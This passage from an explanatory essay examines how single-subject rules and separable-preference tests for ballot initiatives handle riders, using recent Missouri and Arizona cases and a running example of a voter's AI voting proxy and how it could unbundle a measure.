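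States also differ in when they check that an initiative has a single subject. In Utah, the lieutenant governor must reject an initiative with more than one subject before anyone signs the petition. Florida's Supreme Court reviews every initiative before it reaches the ballot. In Missouri, the secretary of state blocked an initiative in August 2026 after its supporters had collected signatures. Montana's Supreme Court struck down a 2016 initiative in 2017, after the election. Organizers waste less work when the check comes early. Opponents who expect to lose at the polls can use a late check to try to stop the measure.

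In many other cases a court acts only if someone sues, so if nobody challenges an obscure rider, no judge will consider whether it belongs in the measure. Challengers of Arizona's packages in 2026 included a city councilman, an advocacy group and several public employee unions.

Voters don't always approve single-subject rules. In 2024, 56 percent of North Dakota voters rejected a measure that would have introduced one. It would also have required more signatures for constitutional initiatives and made voters approve those initiatives at two elections, so anyone who wanted only the single-subject rule had to accept the other two changes.

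### How wide is a subject?

A judge can put any two provisions under one subject by describing it broadly enough, or split almost any provision in two by describing subjects narrowly. Buses and a land sale both concern "city services," and buses alone involve routes, fares and drivers' pay. In 1922 Mississippi's Supreme Court struck down the amendment that created the state's initiative process because the amendment let citizens propose both laws and constitutional amendments.

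Marshfield distinguishes lenient courts from strict ones. Lenient courts accept any sensible theme that connects the parts, and they largely let the drafter choose it. Strict courts ask whether a reasonable voter who supported one part would also support the rest. If such a voter could want one part without the other, these courts find that the measure has two subjects.

Florida's Supreme Court applied the strict approach in 1994 when it rejected an initiative to restore the Everglades and make the sugar industry pay for it. The judges called restoration "politically fashionable" and expected that many people who wanted it would think it unfair to charge the sugar industry alone. They looked for a popular provision that might carry a less popular one, which is close to what Ana would want from a court.

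Four years later, the same court rejected an initiative that would have barred both laws and contracts from limiting patients' choice of health care provider. The judges reasoned that a voter might want to stop the government from limiting that choice but still let people agree to limits in a private contract. Marshfield objects that the judges invented these voters, and that a court could do the same for any initiative. The Everglades ruling has the same weakness, though the judges' guess there was more plausible.

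The breadth of the subject was also at issue in five recent cases from Missouri and Arizona.

| Measure | Main provisions | Theme said to connect them | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri Amendment 3 | Abortion ban; ban on gender-transition treatment for minors | Reproductive health care | Allowed |
| Missouri Amendment 6 | Large majorities needed to change voter-passed measures; no new obstacles to petitions | Citizens' power to make law | Blocked, then allowed |
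| Arizona Proposition 142 | Limits on race-based preferences, on required statements about diversity, and on spending for diversity programs | Government action involving race or ethnicity | Allowed |
| Arizona Proposition 143 | No public money to support unions in schools; no state or local bargaining with any union | Unions in public schools | Struck |
| Arizona Proposition 144 | Citizens-only voting; identification for every voter; ban on foreign money; ballot counting at polling places | Election integrity | Allowed |

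### Missouri's two amendments

Missouri's appeals court ruled in December 2025 that Amendment 3, the package that voters rejected the next November, had a single subject. The court reasoned that gender-transition treatment "may affect the ability to reproduce" and so may be connected with reproductive health care, according to KCUR's *Missouri ballot measure to overturn abortion rights gets a rewrite*. Chemotherapy can also affect fertility, so by this reasoning a measure on abortion could also regulate cancer treatment.

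The same judges wrote the ballot summary that opened with the repeal of the abortion right. That summary probably helped voters more than a lenient reading of the single-subject rule could have. A title that mentioned the land sale would also make Ana's proxy less likely to overlook it.

In the other Missouri case, a group called Respect Missouri Voters turned in more than 350,000 signatures in May 2026 for a citizen-initiated amendment to protect laws that voters had passed. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, whose lawyers had defended Amendment 3 eight months earlier, refused to put it on the ballot, partly because he thought it had too many subjects. His lawyer listed ballot titles, executive powers and the process for amending the constitution as separate topics, according to KBIA's *Court hears arguments that could decide the future of Missouri citizen ballot initiatives*. The group's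 lawyer argued that everything in it served the single purpose of "protecting and strengthening citizen law-making power," as quoted in the Associated Press' *Missouri court rejects petition proposing protections for laws passed by citizen initiative* (2026).

Both descriptions were accurate. Judge Daniel Green preferred the narrow one and kept the initiative off the ballot, writing that it made "sweeping reforms affecting multiple provisions" of the constitution (KCUR, *Missouri judge rejects ballot measure protecting voter-passed initiatives*). The state Supreme Court unanimously reversed him on September 3, five days before the deadline for adding measures by court order. Judge Ginger Gooch dismissed the claim that the initiative covered multiple subjects as meritless, according to KCUR's *Missouri Supreme Court puts Respect Missouri Voters plan on November ballot* (2026). The initiative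 became Amendment 6 and passed 60 to 40 percent, by about 415,000 votes according to a campaign spokesman quoted in KCUR's *Missouri voters gave 2 big wins to direct democracy* (2026).

Amendment 6 may itself protect voters from some riders, because it requires 80 percent support in both chambers before lawmakers can ask voters to change or repeal a citizens' initiative. This covers the 2024 abortion right, as Kohler (2026) notes in *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers to Overturn Citizen-Led Initiatives*. A bare majority of lawmakers can therefore no longer attach a repeal of that right to a popular measure, however closely the two are related. But the requirement applies only to lawmakers and only to measures that came from citizens, and opponents may challenge its extension to initiatives passed since 2010.

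### Arizona's bait

Arizona's courts apply a Separate Amendment Rule to changes in the state constitution. It is a separate-vote requirement, but in practice judges test whether a measure's parts are related much as they would under a single-subject rule. On July 28, 2026, two judges of the same county court applied the Separate Amendment Rule to two measures from the Republican-led legislature and reached opposite results.

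Judge Julie Ann Mata allowed Proposition 142, on race and diversity programs, to go on the Arizona ballot. Fischer (2026), in *DEI restrictions can go on the Arizona ballot, judge rules*, reports that Mata considered whether the provisions are related on their face, concern one section of the constitution and have similar legal effects, and whether lawmakers have traditionally treated them as one subject. The challengers had argued that one provision banned discrimination that was already illegal and was meant to win votes for new limits on speech. Mata found this argument irrelevant to whether the measure could go on the ballot.

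Judge Greg Como struck Proposition 143, on public employee unions. Fischer (2026) reports that Como would have allowed a measure that only stopped public schools from spending taxpayers' money to support unions. But Proposition 143 would also have banned the state and every local government from bargaining with any union. The legislature's lawyers said the ban was meant only for school unions, but Como found that this reading could not be reconciled with the text. He could have decided that both provisions concerned "government dealings with unions," a theme no broader than some that other judges accepted. His ruling seems to have stood, since the list of November's measures in FOX 10 Phoenix's *2026 Election* (2026) skips from Proposition 142 to 144.

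The week before, Judge Adele Ponce had allowed Proposition 144 because each of its provisions "aims to improve election integrity." Randy Keating, a Tempe city councilman, had sued to stop it, telling the court that it combined voter qualifications, identification, ballot counting and campaign finance. He also claimed that some provisions were there to "bait" people (Fischer, 2026). His example was the provision that only citizens could vote, which Arizona voters had already made law in 2004. Keating thought it would attract votes for a measure that might end voting by mail. The measure required identification from everyone, including mail voters, but didn't explain how mail voters would provide it.

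If Keating was right, the measure worked like Ana's package in the case where existing law already pays for her buses. The citizens-only provision still had a little value, because putting it in the constitution would have made it harder to repeal. However, Keating opposed the measure and was guessing at the drafters' motives.

Ponce's test gave her no reason to find out who was right. A provision can be bait even when it is related to the rest of a measure, and the most convincing bait is probably on the same topic. On August 18 Arizona's Supreme Court also let Proposition 144 go to voters, as Fischer (2026) reports in *Court rules proposed election-law changes can go to Arizona voters*.

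A day later, the same court ruled on the measure's title. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes had only 50 words for it and left out the citizens-only provision, reasoning that it was already law and not one of the main changes. The Arizona Daily Star's *Court OKs ballot description of proposed AZ election law changes* reports that supporters of the measure sued to make him rewrite the title and lost, with two justices disagreeing. Their lawsuit suggests they expected the provision to win votes. Leaving the alleged bait out of the title may have protected voters who read only the title, and it would have protected a proxy that worked from the title in the same way.

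Proposition 144 lost. When the Associated Press called the result, 53.1 percent of the votes counted were against it, according to KJZZ's *Arizona voters reject Prop. 144, Republican-backed election overhaul* (2026). The defeat is weak evidence of whether bait works, because the title left the bait out and because Republican measures and candidates did badly in many places that year.

### Judges' politics and the case for leaving it to voters

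If judges can describe a subject as broadly or narrowly as they like, they may choose the description that fits their opinion of the measure. The economist John Matsusaka and the legal scholar Richard Hasen tested this in a 2010 study of appellate judges in five states. Marshfield reports that they collected more than 700 votes by individual judges in more than 150 single-subject cases between 1997 and 2006, and compared the votes with how well each initiative matched the judge's politics.

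Matsusaka and Hasen found that where courts enforced the rule strictly, a judge's political agreement with the initiative was the best predictor of the judge's vote, even after they accounted for several other factors. They called the role of political agreement "huge, perhaps dominant," and noted that most studies in other areas of law had found only modest effects. Results were more predictable in Washington, where courts are more lenient and look for "rational unity" among the parts of a measure.

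The data are now 20 years old, and a correlation can't show what any one judge was thinking. Gilbert used a different method in 2011 and concluded that both the law and ideology influence single-subject decisions, though Matsusaka and Hasen criticized his study. Even if Gilbert is right, an agenda setter who wants to attach a rider would benefit from knowing which judges are likely to hear the case.

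Marshfield argues that courts should therefore let an initiative through if any rational theme connects its parts. He thinks the history he uncovered supports this, because the delegates who adopted the rule wanted to stop trades in private favors but did not object to bargaining over general policy. He also argues that strict enforcement blocks packages that most voters want, and gives an invented example based on Florida's 2024 abortion amendment. Suppose 10 percent of voters want no limits on abortion, 41 percent want it legal only until the fetus is viable, and 49 percent want to keep a near-total ban. An amendment that protects abortion before viability and allows limits afterwards wins 51 percent. A strict court might reject it because the 10 percent have to accept limits they dislike, even though they much prefer the amendment to the ban. These voters are in the same position as Ana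 when the rider is worth −4 to her.

His other main argument is that voters are good at judging packages. He cites research by the political scientist Arthur Lupia on five complicated insurance initiatives in California, which together ran to hundreds of pages. Voters who hadn't read them still voted in line with their preferences by using shortcuts, such as which groups supported or opposed each one. Marshfield concludes that voters can usually tell whether a package is better than the status quo if the campaign is competitive and gives them enough information.

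Defenders of the rule can reply that an initiative gives voters no chance to bargain. Justice Ben Overton of Florida's Supreme Court made this point in a 1984 case, *Fine v. Firestone*, which Ballotpedia quotes. The public has no representatives when an initiative is drafted, so voters with mixed views can only decide which part they feel most strongly about. In a legislature, an opponent of the land sale could at least propose an amendment to remove it, but nobody can change the text by the time Ana sees her ballot.

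They can also point out that Marshfield's argument depends on a competitive campaign. A campaign over abortion will be competitive, but a land sale inside a city bus measure may get no campaign at all, leaving voters few shortcuts. His argument also relies on voters to reject packages that leave them worse off. That makes it weaker still for people whose proxies score unaddressed provisions at zero, because those proxies would not count any harm the provisions do.

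This makes some protection more valuable, but it doesn't make judges better at providing it. Matsusaka and Hasen knew of no evidence that the rule had made measures simpler or voters less confused, and Marshfield found no study showing that strict enforcement had done any good. Gilbert and the legal scholar Robert Cooter have proposed replacing the judge's guesses with evidence of what voters want, which would be one way to answer Marshfield.

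### Ana's package in court

Most of these rules cover statewide measures, so Ana's city might not have one. If it does, a drafter who wants to keep the land sale in the bus measure can title the measure "Public transport" and add a sentence saying that the money from the sale will pay for buses. A lenient court would almost certainly allow this, because the sale now funds the rest of the measure. A court as strict as Florida's might not, since Florida's court rejected a measure in which one provision was to pay for another. The drafter gives up little by adding the sentence, because the city must spend whatever it receives on buses but can still sell the land cheaply to a friend of the councilor.

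The more basic problem is that judges compare the provisions with each other, while Ana's proxy needs to compare them with what it knows about her.

| | Ana has given her view | Ana has never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| **Related to buses** | Lower fares | Land sale that pays for buses |
| **Unrelated to buses** | New library | Rules for beekeepers |

A court that applied the single-subject rule well would keep both provisions in the bottom row out of the bus measure, including the library, which Ana's proxy could have judged correctly. It would allow both provisions in the top row, including the land sale. No court would ask whether Ana had ever thought about public land, because the answer differs from voter to voter.

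Riders that get past a single-subject rule may be the ones most likely to mislead a proxy. If a bus-funding measure included a beekeeping provision, a voter's proxy might notice that the two are unrelated and ask her about it. But a land sale in a section called "Funding for new buses" looks like part of what she already supports. Views on related provisions often do go together, so guessing one from the other is less risky than guessing her view on beekeeping from her view on buses. However, an agenda setter can choose a related provision for which the guess is wrong.

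The rule could still improve the proxy's odds. In the earlier example, agenda setters attached 50 harmful provisions for every 5 helpful ones, each worth −8 or +8 to Ana, and a yes vote lost her about 0.5 points on average. Suppose that courts block half of the harmful packages, because those riders are unrelated to buses, and none of the helpful ones. That leaves 25 harmful riders and 5 helpful ones. The average package that reaches the ballot is then worth

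6 + (5 × 8 − 25 × 8)/30 = 6 − 5.33, or about +0.7.

Voting yes is now the better policy, though five packages in six still leave her 2 points worse off. The gain depends on unrelated riders being harmful more often than related ones. If courts also blocked half the helpful packages, fewer packages would reach the ballot, but the average would still be −0.5. The average would also return to −0.5 if drafters rewrote the 25 blocked riders to look related.

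What Ana gets from a successful lawsuit depends on the remedy. If the package would otherwise pass, the results for her are:

| What the court does | Rider worth −8 | Rider worth −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the package | −2 | +2 |
| Strikes the whole measure | 0 | 0 |
| Removes the land sale, and the buses pass | +6 | +6 |

Como's ruling struck down all of Proposition 143, including the part he would have allowed. A ruling like that protects Ana from the −8 rider, but she loses the buses too, and with the −4 rider she would have been better off without the lawsuit. Under Arizona's constitution, if the title of a citizens' initiative leaves something out, only the omitted part is void. If the title mentioned the buses but not the land sale, Ana could keep the buses without the sale. A drafter can avoid this by mentioning the land in the title, which at least makes the rider easier to notice.

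Marshfield suggests that courts could instead order separate questions on the ballot, much as the SEC's rule requires for shareholders. The sale might still pass with other people's votes and leave Ana at −2, but no longer because her proxy misread her support for buses as support for the sale.

Marshfield would also keep strict review for initiatives that grant private or local benefits, since those were what the rule's first supporters feared. A measure that sold one piece of land to a named buyer would face strict review. If it only authorized the city to sell surplus land, a court might treat it as general policy and defer to the drafter, even if everyone at city hall knew who the buyer would be.

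## Would a test based on voters' preferences work better?

Cooter and Gilbert proposed in 2010 that courts consider how voters think about two provisions instead of how closely the provisions are related. As *Some Skepticism About the “Separable Preferences” Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (Hasen and Matsusaka, 2010) summarizes the test, two provisions are separate subjects if most voters could decide whether they want one without knowing whether the other will pass, but they are a single subject and may share a question if most voters' support for one depends on the other.

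Ana would oppose the land sale whether or not the bus measure passed, and a drafter can't change that by calling the sale "transport policy". If most voters share her preferences, a court using this test would split the package.

### When one view depends on another

Two provisions have four possible outcomes. The table compares Ana with an invented second voter, who would give up the land only in return for better buses.

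| Outcome | Ana | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 |
| Only the buses pass | +6 | +2 |
| Only the land sale passes | −8 | −3 |
| Both pass | −2 | +5 |

Ana's preferences are separable, since she loses 8 points from the sale whether or not the buses pass. The second voter loses 3 points from the sale if the buses fail and gains 3 if they pass, so her answer on the land depends on the buses. But she wants the buses whether or not the land is sold. Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, call preferences partially nonseparable when the answer on one issue depends on the other, but not the reverse.

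The test requires only that a voter's answer stays the same. Suppose better buses made losing the land easier to bear, so that the sale lowered Ana's score by 8 points without them and by 5 with them. She would vote no on the sale in both cases, and a court could safely split the package. But a proxy that added up separate scores would put the package at 6 − 8 = −2, when it was worth 6 − 5 = +1.

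### Why separate votes stop a rider

Cooter and Gilbert (2010), in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, maintain that proper use of their test would eliminate both logrolling and riders, citing a mathematical proof in their original article. Their reasoning is that if most voters can judge each provision separately, they don't have to guess how the vote on the other will go when a court splits the package. Each provision then passes only if a majority wants it. A rider that needed the favored measure's popularity would fail, as would each part of a logroll, because none of them has majority support on its own.

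Suppose that 70 of 100 voters value the buses at +6 and the land sale at −4, and that the other 30 oppose both.

| Question | Votes for and against | Worth to each of the 70 if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Buses and land sale together | 70 to 30 | +2 |
| Buses alone | 70 to 30 | +6 |
| Land sale alone | 0 to 100 | −4 |

In separate votes, the buses pass, the sale fails, and the 70 get +6 instead of +2. Even a perfect proxy could not have got them more than +2 from the package.

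Separate votes can hurt voters when the parts depend on each other. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters want new buses paid for by a parking levy. Each of them values the two together at +4. They value buses without the levy at −3, because the city would cut school spending to pay for them, and the levy without buses also at −3. The other 30 oppose both. As a package, the plan passes 70 to 30. On separate questions, 25 of the 70 might fear that the levy will fail and vote against the buses, but still vote for the levy in case the buses pass. The buses then fail 45 to 55 and the levy passes 70 to 30, so the 70 pay the levy but get no new buses.

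Cooter and Gilbert's test would keep the buses and the levy together, but it would also keep together some packages that voters would be better off splitting. Suppose selling the land would be worth +3 to most voters today but −4 if the buses pass, because the new buses would need the site for a depot. Whether these voters want the sale depends on the buses, so the test allows a package of the two worth 6 − 4 = +2, although the buses alone would be worth +6. Cooter and Gilbert could answer that the sale isn't a rider, since voters would approve it by itself, but the package would still leave voters 4 points worse off than the buses alone.

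Cooter and Gilbert proposed an earlier version of the test in *Chaos, Direct Democracy, and the Single Subject Rule* (2006). Courts would divide an initiative into parts that could work independently, ask whether each would pass in isolation, then remove the riders and keep the popular parts. But if one measure raised money for another, the two would count as one part, so a drafter could have protected the land sale by adding a sentence that spent the proceeds on buses. Under the 2010 test, that sentence would help only if it changed voters' minds. It might win over the second voter, but Ana would still oppose the sale.

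### Do some trades benefit voters?

Hasen and Matsusaka object that the test would also block good bargains. In their example with three voters, one gains 100 points from project A, another gains 100 from project B, and each project leaves the other two 1 point worse off. Each project would fail 1 to 2 on a separate vote, but the two together pass 2 to 1, for a total gain of 196 points. These preferences are separable, so the test would forbid the package.

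Cooter and Gilbert accept the example but reply that a court needs to know whether the average logroll is beneficial. They argue that bargains tend to be efficient when the people affected can negotiate easily. Thousands of voters can't negotiate with one another, and the sponsors who write initiatives don't represent them. They conclude that the average logroll in an initiative is inefficient and probably harmful.

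The last step is weak because an inefficient bargain, though worse than the best one available, can still be better than the status quo. Neither side offers data on how initiative logrolls turn out on average, so the reply gives little more than a reason for suspicion.

In their 2006 paper, Cooter and Gilbert also argued that logrolls make majority decisions unstable. Imagine three voters who each value a different project at +10 and the other two at −2 and −3. Any two projects can pass together, but whichever pair passes, a majority prefers one of the other pairs. For example, a majority would replace A and B with B and C, another would replace that with A and C, and a third would go back to A and B. Legislators could agree to pass all three projects, which would be worth 5 points to each voter, but scattered citizens have no way to make such an agreement. Cooter and Gilbert admit that these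 cycles are hard to observe, because in an apparent cycle voters may simply have changed their minds.

Hasen and Matsusaka's example is a logroll, so it doesn't settle much about riders. As Gilbert argued, a rider leaves the majority worse off than a clean bill would. It can still raise the total if it helps a minority enough. In the example with 70 bus supporters, those supporters lose 280 points altogether from the sale, so the total would rise if each of the other 30 voters gained 10. Cooter and Gilbert conceded this possibility in 2006 but thought it unlikely. The case for blocking riders is therefore stronger than the case for blocking logrolls, even if the test catches both.

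Whether voters benefit also depends on the remedy, as it does under the courts' present tests. Hasen and Matsusaka point out that sponsors may not be able to afford two initiatives, so if a court strikes the whole package, the 70 supporters could lose the buses for good. Removing only the rider avoids this loss, but the judge must then decide which part is the main one. Hasen and Matsusaka worry that sponsors would add a popular "sweetener" to pass a measure and then let a court remove it. If a judge treated the land sale as the main purpose and struck the buses, Ana would end up at −8, worse than with the package.

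### Would judges agree more often?

Hasen and Matsusaka doubt that the test would give judges something to measure, as it is meant to. On the same day in March 2006, Florida's Supreme Court struck down an initiative that created a redistricting commission and required single-member districts, but allowed one that limited marriage to a man and a woman and barred civil unions. A Georgia court struck down a similar marriage measure, but the state's Supreme Court later reversed that decision. Under the new test, each side would bring polls asking voters whether a measure's two parts were linked. Campaigns could choose the wording, or run advertisements telling people that marriage and civil unions were the same issue. Judges facing contradictory polls would go back to guessing what voters think.

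Such guesses seem to depend on the judge's politics. In Hasen and Matsusaka's study, judges in strict states upheld 42 percent of initiatives when they probably disagreed with the policy and 83 percent when they probably agreed.

Cooter and Gilbert reply that sponsors could more easily write measures that satisfy a test with objective elements, so fewer cases would reach court. Ideology already influences judges under the existing tests, and Cooter and Gilbert see no reason the new test would make this worse.

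This answer works well for a state like Florida, where judges already imagine what a reasonable voter would want, because even a flawed poll gives them something besides their own opinion. It is less convincing for lenient states, where judges now face few close decisions and would face more under the test. Cooter and Gilbert deny that their test requires judges to be aggressive, yet they argued in their 2006 paper that the best enforcement would be stricter than most courts practiced. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *What’s Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011), Hasen and Matsusaka wrote that partisan decisions emerge when judges have no neutral principles to guide them. If so, the test's success depends largely on whether polls can reliably show which preferences are separable.

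Maine's election law has a related test. *Welfare restrictions, tax reductions are separate issues* (Bangor Daily News, 2015) quotes a statute on when petitioners should use separate questions. One consideration is whether a voter "would reasonably have different opinions on the different issues." A Republican party chairman had hoped to ask voters a single question on reforming welfare and reducing taxes. Maine's wording would probably separate Ana's buses from the land sale. But it could also separate the buses from the parking levy, since people can disagree about a tax and still want it only if it pays for something.

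### How often preferences are separable

Lacy and Niou measured this in a 2004 survey of Americans. Respondents said, for example, what they wanted to happen to taxes if the government cut education spending by 25 percent, and then if it raised education spending by 25 percent. Anyone whose answer changed had nonseparable preferences on taxes. The survey paired 12 issues this way.

| First issue / second issue | View of the first depends on the second | View of the second depends on the first |
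|---|---|---|
| Taxes / education spending | 53.9% | 50.4% |
| Medicare spending / defense spending | 36.1% | 34.5% |
| Immigration / national health care | 24.8% | 18.1% |
| Free trade / privatizing Social Security | 23.5% | 9.9% |
| Assault weapons ban / background checks | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| Same-sex adoption / same-sex marriage | 8.9% | 4.6% |

If a court required more than half of voters to see a link, taxes and education spending would be the only pair to count as one subject. The two gun measures would need separate votes, although a lenient court could easily call both gun control. The test would therefore split many packages that courts now allow. Separate ballots would force some voters to guess, including the roughly one third of respondents who had linked views on Medicare and defense spending. Lacy and Niou chose the pairs themselves, so the table can't show how common linked preferences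 are in real ballot packages.

Some of the changed answers may be mistakes. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* (2026) reports that Libby Jenke and Gary King found that roughly 23 percent of respondents answer differently when a survey asks the same question twice. Many of the figures in the table are no higher than that. But if the changes were all accidental, they should go in both directions about equally often. 46.7 percent of respondents wanted taxes to rise with education spending and only 7.2 percent wanted the opposite, so most of that link is probably real. For Medicare spending, the split was 18.5 to 17.6 percent, which could reflect real disagreement or a good deal of noise.

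The order of questions matters too. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) reports two experiments in which nonseparable preferences explained why answers changed with the order of the questions, while political knowledge, party and ideology did not. If a pollster asks about the buses first, people who see the two as linked could therefore answer differently about the land.

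Later work supports the view that linked preferences are common. Stoetzer and Zittlau, in *Multidimensional spatial voting with non-separable preferences*, analyzed elections in the Netherlands, the United States and Germany and found that voters' economic and social preferences were nonseparable. But they studied votes for parties and candidates, and their model assumes the link is the same for every voter. A court therefore couldn't use the model to estimate what share of voters would link two provisions on a ballot.

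### Provisions that voters have never considered

All this evidence concerns issues that people had at least heard of. Ana has never thought about selling the land, so she may have no preference for the test to measure. The claims here about the problems this causes for polls and AI proxies rest on reasoning, not experimental results.

If a pollster lets people answer "no opinion", Ana can give that answer to both versions of the question, with the buses and without them. Since her answer doesn't change, the court could treat her preferences as separable. This would be a sensible default, because it gives the land its own question, where voters have more reason to look into it.

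But if the pollster requires a yes or no, people without an opinion may answer at random. Half of them would then give different answers to the two versions and appear to have linked preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 voters have no opinion and 22 of the other 40 really do have linked preferences. The poll would count 30 + 22 = 52 voters as having linked preferences, and the court would allow the package, although only 22 voters had a reason to want the provisions together.

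A better poll would explain both provisions to a random sample of voters before asking their views. It could show what people would think after learning about the land, without the whole city having to study the ballot. But if most of the sample saw a link, the court would leave the provisions together, even if Ana saw none.

Asking AI proxies would be cheaper. A court could ask every proxy in the city whether its principal would support the land sale if the bus provision passed, and whether they would if it failed. The answers might be useful for provisions that principals have discussed. But each proxy would have to guess about the land sale, and it could make the same mistake as when it votes.

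Suppose that, according to the measure, the sale will pay for the buses. A proxy with no information about Ana except that she wants buses may answer yes to the sale if the buses pass and no if they fail. It would then report that her view of the sale depends on the buses, when she opposes the sale either way. A proxy that scores the land at zero would give the same answer whether or not the buses pass, which counts as separable. That would help Ana here, but only by accident, because the proxy would still have no information about her view of the land.

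If many proxies use the same model, the first kind of mistake could decide the case. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters use the same model as their proxy, and that a third of all voters really see a link between the buses and the sale. If the court asks the other 60 voters directly, 20 of them report a link. If all 40 proxies also report one, the total is 60 and the package stays together. The proxies can then make the same inference on election day and cast 40 votes for the package.

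An agenda setter with a copy of the model could try different wordings until the model's output showed a link. Leaving the proxies out of the poll would prevent this, but the court would then have to ask the 40 principals themselves, or at least a sample of them, about a piece of land that most had never considered.

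## How can a proxy take a package apart before it votes?

Even if no court will split the measure, Ana's proxy can judge the provisions one by one and then work out what they are worth to her together. This prevents most of the errors that led the proxy to score the package at +6, but it can't show what the land is worth to Ana.

### Ana's package, step by step

The proxy starts by listing the operative provisions, meaning the parts of the text that change what someone must do, may do or will receive. It leaves out titles and statements of purpose.

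| Step | Result for Ana's package | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the text into operative provisions | Fund the buses; sell the land | Judging everything by the main topic |
| 2. State what each provision changes | Unfunded buses get money; city land goes to a buyer | Counting benefits that existing law already provides |
| 3. Match each provision to evidence of Ana's views | Buses: her stated support. Land: nothing | Guessing from her party, the sponsor or her other views |
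| 4. Mark provisions without evidence | Land: unknown | Scoring silence at zero |
| 5. Check which provisions depend on one another | Neither needs or pays for the other | Adding values that don't add up |
| 6. Give each provision a value and a range | Buses: +6. Land: −8 to +8 | Treating a guess as knowledge |
| 7. Combine them | Package: −2 to +14, with all the doubt coming from the land | Reporting one confident number |

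The range for the land comes from the earlier assumption that the sale could be worth +8 or −8 to her. Where the package's average worth falls within its own range still depends on the selection effect.

Unbundling still doesn't let the proxy distinguish the −8 rider from the −4 rider that Ana would accept, but the proxy now has a record of the information it lacks.

The range has to depend on what the provision does, because a fixed range would limit an agenda setter no better than a fixed deduction would. For example, the range should be narrower for selling one vacant lot than for selling every park in the city.

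To state what a provision changes, a proxy has to check dates. A proxy that looked only at the law on election day would have missed that Missouri's Amendment 3 kept some existing bans from expiring.

A proxy shouldn't skip a provision just because it changes only a few words, since the length of a change is a poor guide to its importance. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested language models on Thai legal questions, giving them either the law in force for the case or the current text. When an amendment had changed the rule that decided the case, the models scored lower with the current text. The size of the amendment was only weakly related to the drop in scores.

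### Provisions the proxy doesn't find

Language models split short, standardized documents well. *A Two-Stage Architecture for NDA Analysis* (2026) used one to divide non-disclosure agreements into clauses, and the clauses averaged 0.95 out of 1 for preserving the essential information. Legislation is less regular. *DOCKET* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to split proposed US regulations into provisions, gives examples of single sections that contain several, so a proxy can't rely on section headings to separate them.

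Longer contracts are harder to take apart. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked models to extract 26 kinds of information, such as termination terms and payment periods, from 24 contracts that lawyers had labeled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 86 percent of what the lawyers had marked, and 78 percent of its answers were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 90 percent, but only 69 percent of its answers were correct. A voting proxy might do better with a model that, like GPT-5.4, misses less and raises more false alarms, because the proxy can discard false alarms but can't judge provisions it never found.

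Lincoln and colleagues work for a company whose own model came first in the test, and they report no significance tests. Their strict scoring may also have marked some correct answers wrong because of formatting. But the test was easier than a ballot in one way, because the models knew which 26 things to look for, while a rider could concern anything.

Some systems never read the whole text. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used a language model to search Greek laws for vague terms, circular references and exceptions that cancel a minister's promise. A proxy could usefully check for these, but the system cut each law off after 15,000 characters, which is only a few pages. If Ana's proxy did the same, an agenda setter could hide the land sale by putting it near the end.

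A close match with the official explanation doesn't show that a model has found everything either. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared six models' output on 15 Romanian legislative changes with the official explanatory statements. Another language model rated how closely they matched, and the best models averaged about 4.6 out of 5. But someone hiding a rider would probably leave it out of the official statement, and a proxy that also left it out would score well.

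A definition can hide what a provision does, even from a proxy that reads every clause. Suppose Ana's measure lets the city sell "surplus transit assets", which sounds like old buses, but a definition 30 pages later includes the public land. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found a real contract in which "Trademarks" meant only the names on an attached list. Without that definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra gave the wrong answer about which names a distributor had to watch for.

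Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6-terra 1,500 such questions about commercial contracts, in a sample that overrepresented difficult ones. It answered 78.7 percent correctly without the definition and 84 percent with it. With the definition, the model corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Models wrote the questions and answer keys, so flaws in the test may account for some of these errors. Some definitions may also have referred to parts of the contract that the model didn't have.

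The proxy can't rely on noticing that a definition is missing. In a test with invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated 41 percent of its wrong answers in all ten further attempts. When the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, the model's stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance.

One remedy is to copy each definition into every provision that uses it before judging any of them. GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6 Astra nearly always followed a new meaning when the prompt stated it, so finding the definition is probably the harder part. Wu and Xiao found that when a search retrieved passages from a contract, the results included the definition the model needed only 29 to 44 percent of the time. The system in *Transformer-Based Extraction of Statutory Definitions from the U.S. Code* (2025) still handled some cases poorly, including definitions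 that refer to one another or apply to distant sections.

An agenda setter can also divide one harm among many provisions. Suppose 20 small clauses shorten the notice period for the land sale, waive the appraisal, lower the minimum price and so on, and each is worth −0.4 to Ana. Together they are worth −8, but a proxy that ignores anything smaller than half a point would count none of them. The proxy should also group provisions by what they affect and who gains from them, then judge each group. Checking every combination would be laborious, since 20 provisions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

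### Evidence about something else

The proxy can't reliably match a provision to Ana's views if it stretches her remarks to cover new matters. She may once have complained that the city was letting an empty building rot. A model that has to state her view of the land sale could cite that complaint as support for selling public property. The proxy should keep her exact words and record what she was choosing between at the time, as with her vote for the library and the parking-lot sale.

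It also helps to let the model answer that there is no evidence. *ContractEval* (2025) instructed models reviewing contracts that they could reply that no clause was relevant. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on questions about people's rankings, including some that the rankings couldn't settle. The models did far worse on the unsettled questions, and in some settings they almost never recognized that the answer was open.

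Adding an option for "not enough information" helped on some tasks, but it made Claude 4.5 Sonnet choose that option for some comparisons that the rankings settled. A proxy with this fault might mark Ana's support for the buses as unknown too. All four models are older than today's best, so a designer would need to test current ones for both faults.

Relevant evidence still leaves some doubt. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports wrong predictions about Brazilian volunteers. A real proxy should therefore use a range for the buses too, but the example keeps them at +6 for simplicity.

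### When the parts don't add up

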